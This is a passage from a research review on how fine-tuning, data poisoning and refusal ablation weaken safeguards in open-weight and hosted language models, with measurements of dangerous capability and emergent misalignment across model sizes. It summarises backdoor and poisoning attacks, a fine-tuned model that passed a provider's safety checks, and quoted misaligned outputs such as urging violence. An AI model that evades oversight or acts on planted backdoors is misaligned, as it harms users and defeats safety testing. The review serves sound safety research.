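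The damage was also easy to repair. Ten safety examples brought the compliance rate back to zero. After a much longer fine-tuning run on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Ten examples could hardly have taught a model what counts as harmful across many subjects, so this is good evidence that the model still had that knowledge. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that models could still recognise harm after fine-tuning had weakened their refusals.

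Another explanation is that a few unusual examples in a harmless dataset cause most of the damage because they conflict with the model's safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by selecting the examples that conflicted with it least. In most cases this reduced the damage, but the compliance rate still rose above 50%. Removing outliers from a dataset is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

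More refusal training beforehand helped only a little. A version of the Llama model given about 10,000 extra safety examples started with a compliance rate of zero and reached 59.6% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger models behave the same way. If refusals in those models also depend on a thin connection near the output, there is no obvious reason extra parameters elsewhere would protect it.

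### Whether larger models learn harmful behaviour faster

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, used the kind of weak attack that can reveal differences between model sizes. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on harmless data mixed with harmful examples, which made up at most 2% of the total. This is called data poisoning. Depending on the dataset, models learned to answer harmful requests, show a political bias, or write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The last of these is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

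Larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour from the same data. For harmful requests, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, assuming the published regression uses natural logarithms. That is a modest effect for such a large difference in size. The trend was statistically significant for harmful requests and political bias. For insecure code, the trend was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

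Bowen and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn faster from a few examples, whatever the examples teach. Refusals may also be easier to remove from larger models. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and its measure of harmfulness, like the one in TamperBench, gives credit for specific and convincing answers. Part of the trend for harmful requests may therefore be due to larger models writing better answers. This is less likely to explain the result for political bias, which takes little skill to express.

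Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception, because its larger versions were less susceptible than its smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually easy to corrupt, so the trend may come from that model's weakness instead of a larger model's resistance. But later evidence suggests that the larger one is also unusually resistant. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 resisted best, although one of six fine-tuning methods still worked on it. How a developer trains a model can evidently matter more than a moderate difference in size.

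Earlier evidence was mixed. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that a 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended errors as a 770-million-parameter model. In another of the paper's experiments, however, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was less affected than the smaller ones.

Some attacks may only work on capable models. Bowen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers hid harmful training examples in a cipher. GPT-4 learned the cipher and then gave harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 couldn't learn it, which made the weaker model safer against this attack.

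Attackers could plant poisoned documents on the public web, where developers collect training data. Larger models train on more data, so they would be much harder to poison if an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is the case in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a larger study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more data. They planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

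The number of documents needed stayed the same even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the extra clean data did not protect them. Souly and colleagues regard their results as consistent with Bowen and colleagues' finding that larger models learn harmful behaviour faster. If clean data dilutes the effect of the poisoned documents even slightly, larger models must be a little more susceptible to make up for it, but if there is no dilution, size may make no difference.

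Making a model produce gibberish, however, is very different from making it stop refusing harmful requests. Souly and colleagues also taught models to answer harmful requests after a trigger, but only by fine-tuning, and only in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. Increasing the clean data for the Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. These tests show that adding clean data is a poor defence, but they don't compare model sizes.

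Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the initial training stage would survive a developer's later safety training, so this is also uncertain. They cite earlier work in which backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but those backdoors were added after the initial training. If the same holds for backdoors from documents planted on the web, larger models would be no harder to poison than small ones, and their backdoors would be harder to remove.

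### Fine-tuning as a hosted service

A provider that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's data, control the training method, and test the finished model. Early experiments found gaps in all three checks.

Qi and colleagues found that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted all 100 of their openly harmful examples in 2023. The company's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of them, but GPT-4 classified all 100 as harmful when asked to judge them, so better screening was already possible. The researchers then wrote ten examples that trained the model to be obedient but contained no harmful content. None of the screening tools they tried flagged these examples, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on them raised the share of its answers graded most harmful from zero to 87.3%.

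Harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a provider can't rely only on screening out harmful data. It can add its own safety examples to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with their 100 harmful ones, the share of worst-grade answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning.

The provider can also choose a training method that can weaken safeguards less. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, training the Llama model on 100 harmless examples led to a compliance rate of 75.4% with ordinary fine-tuning but only 2.4% with LoRA. With 5,000 examples, the rate under LoRA reached 44.8%. LoRA also offers little protection against harmful data, since Lermen and colleagues used it to deliberately remove Llama 2's safeguards.

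Testing a model after fine-tuning catches some attacks that screening misses. By 2024 OpenAI was testing fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and it disabled the ones that Bowen and colleagues had trained on harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo and the older GPT-4 had no such check, and both became moderately harmful. GPT-4o was therefore better protected than the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, but this was because of OpenAI's testing, not its size.

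Bowen and colleagues used slightly altered training data to produce a version of GPT-4o that passed OpenAI's checks and refused only 4% of harmful requests, down from 94% before fine-tuning. One of them came up with the idea in a morning and carried it out in an afternoon.

Backdoors are a particular problem for such tests. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose answers received the worst grade on 4.2% of harmful requests without a trigger and 63.3% of the same requests with one. A tester who didn't know the trigger might find the model acceptable. A provider that keeps running a safety classifier on the model's outputs has another chance to catch the harmful answers.

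These results come from services as they were in 2023 and 2024. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing them, and providers have presumably improved their screening since.

### Tamper-resistant training

Developers of open-weight models can't add checks after release, so researchers have tried to make the weights resist fine-tuning attacks. A well-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), simulates these attacks during training and adjusts the model's weights so that the attacks fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR as the first method to withstand the paper's tests and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was feasible.

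TAR did less well in TamperBench. Hossain and colleagues tested the publicly released TAR version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Under the worst attack, its harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's 0.88. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Most of this drop came from wrong answers, and the rest came from answers in the wrong format. A model can be safer because it has become less capable, but few people would choose to use such a model.

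Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three 8-billion-parameter models. None reliably withstood the attacks. On the two post-trained models, four defences left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score. Another two cut the Llama models' general scores to between 7% and 9% but still left them with harmfulness scores of at least 0.70.

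Some defences worked against a deliberately weakened attack, which used less training and very little harmful data. Booster, a defence the researchers tuned against this attack, lowered the Qwen3 model's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of the two defences they tuned. These methods may therefore be useful against accidents or half-hearted attempts, but a determined attacker can train for longer.

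Developers have tended to overestimate their defences against harmful fine-tuning. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps.

An attacker may not need to fine-tune a protected model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used simple, well-known methods without fine-tuning to attack models that had these defences. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96% across three sets of harmful requests. Kuo and colleagues say the defences fail because they were designed on the assumption that an attacker has to teach the model something harmful. Models already contain a good deal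 of harmful knowledge from their initial training, so the attacker only has to extract it. Larger models usually contain more knowledge, so a defence that only blocks new learning leaves more for an attacker to extract.

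## Measurements of dangerous capability before and after removal, by model size

An attacker can remove the refusals from a large model about as easily as from a small one, so the difference in risk depends mostly on how much help each model then gives. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* is the most direct test of this. Dombrowski and colleagues evaluated eleven models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safeguards.

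### How the toolkit measures danger

An ideal test would use realistic dangerous requests and compare each model's answers with an expert's. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself help attackers. They measured knowledge and compliance separately instead, and multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The accuracy figure comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions concern knowledge related to weapons and attacks but are harmless in themselves. One asks whether mustard gas is a solid, liquid or gas at room temperature. The researchers took whichever option from A to D the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so they could score the model even when its most likely response was a refusal. *Forcing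 a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that, in two models with 8 billion parameters, demanding a letter is enough to suppress refusals on this test. A high WMDP score is therefore not evidence that a model will answer a dangerous request.

To measure compliance, the researchers used 1,111 openly dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. One language model generated the questions, and another classified each answer as compliant or not.

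The researchers removed safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples and by refusal ablation, which edits a model to suppress the internal activity behind refusals. They also fine-tuned on 50 or 1,000 examples with safe answers, to imitate accidental removal. They couldn't apply refusal ablation to the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, and it failed on the smallest Qwen model.

### Results for the two families

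These are the biology results for fine-tuning on harmful examples. The last two columns multiply accuracy by compliance.

| Model | Accuracy after removal | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3B | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Llama 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
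| Llama 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 45% | 74% | 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 32B | 82% | 20% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 0.18 | 0.77 |

In the Llama family, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed these scores. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. Dombrowski and colleagues reported compliance of up to 95% after removal, and refusal ablation raised compliance to 98% or more in the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

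Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models get larger, which is true overall, though the trend isn't smooth. Llama 3.3 70B already complied with 18% of the biology requests before removal, and the older Llama 3.1 70B complied with 39%. They left the older model off their graphs because its results overlapped with the newer one's. The older model's safety gap was about 0.34, close to the 0.32 of the 1-billion-parameter model, because it had far more knowledge but its safeguards had been preventing less. A narrow gap can therefore mean either that a model is weak or that its safeguards were poor, so the value after removal is a better guide to danger than the gap.

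The same problem affects the Qwen results. Between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, the product after removal rose by 0.24, while the product before removal fell by 0.33. More than half of the widening in the gap therefore came from larger models refusing more often when their safeguards were on. The smallest Qwen model refused few requests even before removal. Fine-tuning damaged it so much that it answered fewer dangerous requests and got more biology questions wrong, which made it safer by this measure.

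Fine-tuning also did less damage to larger models' general answers. The researchers asked each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model rate the replies. Ratings typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points after fine-tuning. When the models were fine-tuned on harmful examples, the drop was 22 points for the smallest Llama model and 5 points for the largest. The product leaves out this loss of quality, so it may understate the larger model's advantage. But Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues explain in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025) that the ratings ignore whether an answer is true, so they don't measure how reliable the advice would be.

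Accidental removal was nearly as effective in some models. Fifty examples with safe answers raised compliance with biology requests from 2% to 34% in the smallest Llama model, from 0% to 74% in the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 3% to 60% in the largest. The models refused less even though many of these examples showed an explicit refusal of a harmful request.

### Why tests with safeguards on hide the growth

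The smallest and largest Llama models scored 0.01 and 0.03 with their safeguards on, and 0.33 and 0.68 after fine-tuning. Someone who tested them only with safeguards on would probably have judged both harmless.

The difference was invisible because the result is compliance multiplied by accuracy, so larger models' higher accuracy barely affects it as long as they refuse nearly everything. Raising accuracy from 57% to 85% adds less than 0.01 to the product at 3% compliance, but 0.22 at 80% compliance.

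With safeguards on, the product for Qwen falls from 0.50 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.18 at 72 billion, which misleadingly suggests that larger models are safer. After removal, it rises from 0.53 to 0.77 over the same range.

A developer can still learn something without removing a model's safeguards. WMDP accuracy was nearly the same before and after removal, so an ordinary multiple-choice test would have shown the growth in knowledge, but not how readily the model gives that knowledge to an attacker or whether it can turn the knowledge into usable instructions. Tse and colleagues therefore treat ordinary tests as a lower bound on what a model could do in the worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for analysing the harm open-weight models could do after malicious fine-tuning.

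### How much more dangerous the larger model is

Suppose that both the smallest and the largest Llama model comply with 95% of dangerous requests after removal. With accuracies of 55% and 85%, their scores are

0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 0.52 and 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

The largest model scores about 1.5 times as high as the smallest. However, someone who knows nothing can get a quarter of four-choice questions right by guessing. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so

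*k* = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

This reduces 55% to 40% and 85% to 80%. The largest model now appears to know twice as much as the smallest.

Even this correction overstates what small models know, because WMDP answers are easier to guess than they should be. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, three models all answered 405 of the biology questions, nearly a third of the set, correctly without seeing the question.

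The assumed compliance rate of 95% is also too high for the smallest model, which complied with only 58% of biology requests after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 80% for the largest. The next table shows how the comparison changes with each assumption. Its right-hand column uses the measured accuracies of 57% and 85%.

| What a model with no knowledge would score | Smallest and largest, 95% compliance | Smallest and largest, measured compliance |
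|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.52 and 0.81 (1.5 times) | 0.33 and 0.68 (2.1 times) |
| 25%, by guessing at random | 0.38 and 0.76 (2.0 times) | 0.25 and 0.64 (2.6 times) |
| 42%, by choosing the longest option | 0.21 and 0.70 (3.3 times) | 0.15 and 0.59 (4.0 times) |

The smallest model scored only 40% in chemistry and 35% in cybersecurity. When the calculation uses measured compliance and corrects for random guessing, the largest model's result in these subjects is about five times the smallest model's.

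None of these ratios is a believable estimate of relative danger. The uncorrected scores imply that a 1-billion-parameter model is more than half as dangerous as one with 405 billion, but the smaller model couldn't give anything close to half the practical help with a serious attack. The measure also can't exceed 1, so no future model could score more than about 1.5 times as high as the fine-tuned Llama 405B. Biology accuracy already seems to be approaching that limit, since it rose by 9 points between 8 and 70 billion parameters but by only 3 between 70 and 405 billion.

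One reason is that differences in reliability compound over the steps of an attack. If the corrected accuracies of 40% and 80% were the two models' chances of completing each step of a ten-step attack, the larger model would succeed 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often. Nothing justifies treating WMDP scores as success rates for the steps of an attack, but the example shows that the same two scores could fit either a twofold or a thousandfold difference in danger.

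Multiplying two averages also assumes that compliance and correctness are unrelated. The smallest Llama model answered 57% of questions correctly on one test and complied with 58% on the other. If both tests had used the same questions, it could have done both on anywhere from 15% to 57% of them. For the largest model, the range would be 65% to 80%. The largest model's share would be higher in every case, but it could be anywhere from 1.1 to 5.3 times the smallest model's.

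The tests used different questions, and those in WMDP are benign. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that if models answer dangerous questions less accurately than benign ones, their measure overestimates dangerous capability. I expect this error to be larger for small models, because recognising the right option is much easier than writing a complete and correct procedure. The compliance score may partly hide the problem or count it twice. If the judge marks a muddled answer as a failure to comply, a weak model loses marks for ability in both the compliance and accuracy scores.

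The models' safeguards were also fairly weak by design, because developers had trained the models to refuse but hadn't specifically hardened them against tampering. It is therefore unclear how large the gap would be for models with stronger protection, though the later TamperBench results give little reason to expect that existing hardening methods would close it.

The toolkit does not test whether models can use tools or carry out plans. Its results therefore apply to models that answer questions, and they probably understate the advantage of a capable agent, which can find and correct its own mistakes. The study also covers only two model families, both from 2024, so it is weak evidence for a general trend. It gives good reason to think that a large model without safeguards is more dangerous than a small model from the same family without safeguards, but almost no information about how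 much more dangerous.

### Evidence from newer work

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) avoided one weakness of the product measure by testing compliance and ability on the same task. They asked three Qwen2.5 coding models to rewrite safe Python programs so that an attacker could tamper with the programs' database commands. Such examples are useful for training software that detects security flaws. Automated checkers looked for the flaw, and two of the researchers inspected every program that a checker flagged.

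| Model size | Refusals before removal | Success after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Almost none | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 5% or 73%, depending on the set of programs | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 88–97% |

With its safeguards on, the largest of the three models would have looked like the safest. After refusal ablation nearly eliminated refusals, it was about as capable as the middle model and far more capable than the smallest, which has 3 billion parameters. Removing the smallest model's safeguards gave an attacker almost no advantage, because that model rarely refused and often failed anyway.

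The difference in success between 3 and 7 billion parameters is much larger than multiple-choice scores would suggest. In the Safety Gap Toolkit, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models got 41% of cybersecurity questions right at 1.5 billion parameters and 53% at 7 billion. The comparison is rough because the success rates come from different versions of the models, but it fits the idea that a modest improvement in knowledge can greatly affect whether a model completes a task.

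Success then levelled off, presumably because the task was easy. The instructions specified exactly what kind of flaw to introduce and how. A harder task might separate the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and perhaps much larger ones too. This result is better evidence of ability after removal than the product is, but it covers one narrow task and three fairly small models.

No published study seems to have repeated the full Safety Gap Toolkit comparison on the models of 2026, but some researchers have tested parts of it. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) applied refusal ablation to 24 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. General-knowledge scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by at most 0.028, and all but one model's score changed by 0.006 or less. The drop in refusals depended on the particular model, especially its safety training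 and architecture, and not on its size.

This suggests that even the largest open models keep their knowledge after their safeguards are removed. But the edits were often mild, which weakens the evidence, because a model is likely to keep its knowledge when an edit barely changes its behaviour. On average, the edits reduced refusals of cybercrime requests by only 15.5 percentage points, and they had no effect on two models.

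The trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2, also shows how much compliance rates depend on the choice of questions. After the same edit, its refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7% on the researchers' own questions, but only from 88% to 51% on questions from established tests. The edited model would look almost twice as dangerous if the product were calculated from the researchers' questions rather than the established tests.

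Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, used several editing methods to remove safeguards from older and newer models from four developers, ranging from 4 to 32 billion parameters. Average scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points, but one model lost 13.2 points on a programming test. Removal therefore leaves abilities roughly intact on average, though a multiple-choice test can miss damage to skills an attacker might need.

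Young also repeated the search for the best edit on two of the smaller models with a different random starting point. The share of harmful requests that the edited models refused changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and in one case by 25.2. If fine-tuning is similarly variable, the difference in compliance between Llama 8B (73%) and Llama 405B (80%) in the toolkit's results could easily be due to chance. The rise in accuracy with size is better supported, since it existed before anyone changed the models.

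An answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless to an attacker. A separate classifier rated as harmful only 75% of the answers from Young's larger edited models that the main judge did not class as refusals. Young also cites an experiment in which removing refusals raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but improved the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

Studies that give people a task with and without AI help come closer to measuring harm, because they estimate the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists such studies for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's 2024 trial, with 100 participants, found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, and it wasn't statistically significant. In a later trial, participants using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did 2.53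 times as well as those without it, while those using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. In a 2026 study of 57 novices, access to several leading models made answers about four times as accurate, though the novices worked only on computers. A small laboratory study in 2025 found no evidence of a benefit.

The larger benefits mostly come from more capable models, which is consistent with a link between capability and danger. But the studies also differ in their tasks and participants, and developers rarely publish parameter counts for hosted models. The comparison between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is the most informative because the same trial covered both. It suggests that a better model can make a substantial difference even when the weaker one is already good enough to help.

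## Experiments on whether fine-tuning misaligns larger models more

In the tests so far, a person asks a model for something harmful. Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behavior gives harmful responses on unrelated subjects without being asked for them. If larger models are more prone to this, a careless customer could do more damage by fine-tuning a large model than a small one.

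Betley and colleagues reported the effect in February 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity, all in conversations unrelated to programming. A copy trained on secure code did not do this, so the security flaws seem to have caused the behavior, rather than fine-tuning itself.

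This misalignment differs from the loss of refusals that even harmless fine-tuning can cause, and a test that counts only refusals can miss it. When Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the insecure-code model refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the secure-code model. But on eight open-ended questions from the original study, such as what the model would wish for, 7.5% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% of the secure-code model's. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which gave harmful answers to harmless questions while its answers to harmful ones hardly changed.

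### Results for 13 models

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the experiment on 12 open-weight models and GPT-4o. They fine-tuned one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, then repeated this with a second random seed to vary the chance elements of training. Each copy completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The study covered more than a million responses. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship", but after training on insecure code, it described confronting the person with a gun.

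The table gives the number of points by which the insecure copy scored below the secure one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant drop.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
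| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 0.07 | No result |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly affected both times. GPT-4o, which has an estimated 200 billion parameters, dropped by 2.38 points. Across all 13 models, the correlation between model size and the drop was 0.67. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be weak or very strong.

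Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the effect doesn't reliably appear below about 200 billion parameters. The table supports this only loosely. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance on its first seed (p = 0.051), and its average drop of 1.5 points was larger than Qwen3-235B's 1.1. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which is DeepSeek-V3.1 before its later training, has as many parameters as that model, the most affected one, but dropped half as far and was significantly affected only once. Something in the later training apparently matters as well as size.

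Comparisons within a model family are more informative because they hold the developer constant. Among the finished Qwen3 models, the average drop rose from zero at 4 billion parameters to 0.3 at 30 billion and 1.1 at 235 billion. The finished Llama models showed no such rise between 8 and 70 billion. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o alone could account for the overall correlation. They also set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, separately for each model, so some of the trend might come from higher learning rates.

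They then fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice. This time all 12 became misaligned, including the smallest, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. This is stronger evidence for a link, but many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, so the test partly measured what the models had just learned. On a separate test of truthfulness, which has less of this problem, seven of the 12 models became less truthful, and the correlation with size was 0.72.

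Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that began better aligned lost more alignment after training on insecure code (r = −0.60), even after controlling for size. But initial alignment did not predict the gap between copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code (r = −0.15). Well-aligned models may lose more alignment from any fine-tuning, and a model with a high score also has more room to fall. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), four models with different levels of initial alignment all became misaligned, and their worst answers were similarly extreme. A good safety score before fine-tuning therefore gives little assurance that a model will be safe afterwards.

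### Contrary evidence from smaller models

*The Devil in the Details* (Dickson et al., 2025) found a trend in the other direction. Among models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were less misaligned (r = −0.63), but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Schreiber and Goldstein put the study's statistical power at 49%, so it had only about an even chance of detecting a real trend of that strength. The result is weak evidence that larger models are safer, and it doesn't rule out the opposite.

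Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reported emergent misalignment across model families and sizes, including very small models, after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, also produced it in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

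Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison, fine-tuning eight models on each of 13 datasets. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the same subject as the training data. In the table, 0 means no change from the original model and 1 means the worst possible result.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average shift towards misalignment |
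|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.22 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.31 |

Misalignment showed no clear relationship with model size, either overall or within the two families that appear twice. The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, were the least affected, which might be encouraging. However, the fine-tuning method could change only part of most layers in Qwen3.8, which may explain its result. Ministral lost nearly 7 points of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset.

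On average, the models' refusal rate changed by at most about 6 percentage points in either direction. Of the eight behaviours, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons changed least. The models had become worse mainly in their own conduct, and much less in how readily they assisted misuse.

### How the results could fit together

Differences in training data probably explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of eight fields misaligned it more than training it on insecure code did. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice, but never after training on insecure code. The 8-billion-parameter version gave misaligned answers at most 9% of the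 time after training on the medical data.

One reason may be that advice resembles the questions in the tests. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. They also found that a fine-tuned model's answers were more harmful when the original model represented the question and the training data similarly. Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more readily to new topics within the same kind of task than to new kinds of task on the same topic. A model trained to give bad medical advice is therefore more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a misleading summary of a medical article.

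Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, estimated from results on 12 models and 20 datasets that the choice of dataset accounted for about 33% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of model for 19%. Another 40% came from particular combinations of the two, though this figure includes measurement noise. A trend with model size on one dataset may therefore not hold on another.

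The studies also measured different things. Most researchers use eight questions that the original study selected because the answers were interesting. The misalignment rate was 20% on those questions, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The eight questions can also miss real changes. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code scored zero for misalignment on them but had become noticeably more discriminatory.

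The usual scoring also ignores incoherent answers, which may understate misalignment in small models. Fine-tuning reduced the share of coherent answers by 27 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by 13 points in the 32-billion-parameter one. Some of the smaller model's discarded answers might have counted as misaligned if they had been coherent.

In other studies, "misalignment" means lost refusals. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes Qwen3 models trained repeatedly on their own outputs. Misalignment increased more in larger models, with a steady trend from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. But the prompts were harmful requests, and the smallest models already complied with many of them, so they had fewer refusals to lose.

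Dickson and colleagues tested no models above 32 billion parameters and Domingues and colleagues tested none above 70 billion, so neither study could have found an effect that appears only in the largest models. Random variation is also a problem, since the two results for Llama-3.1-70B in Schreiber and Goldstein's table differ by more than a point, about as much as the whole effect in Qwen3-235B.

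These results are consistent with the idea that data that pushes a model strongly towards harm can misalign models of any size, while weaker data such as insecure code reliably misaligns only some very large ones. Size would then be a risk factor, but a less important one than the data. This is still a guess, because nobody has yet tested it with several datasets and many seeds on a single model family that extends to hundreds of billions of parameters.

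### Stopping early and other remedies

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In five of the seven training runs where insecure code had misaligned the model, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. In the other two, the model kept 75% and 87%. DeepSeek-V3.1, the worst affected, had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of about 40, before any significant misalignment appeared.

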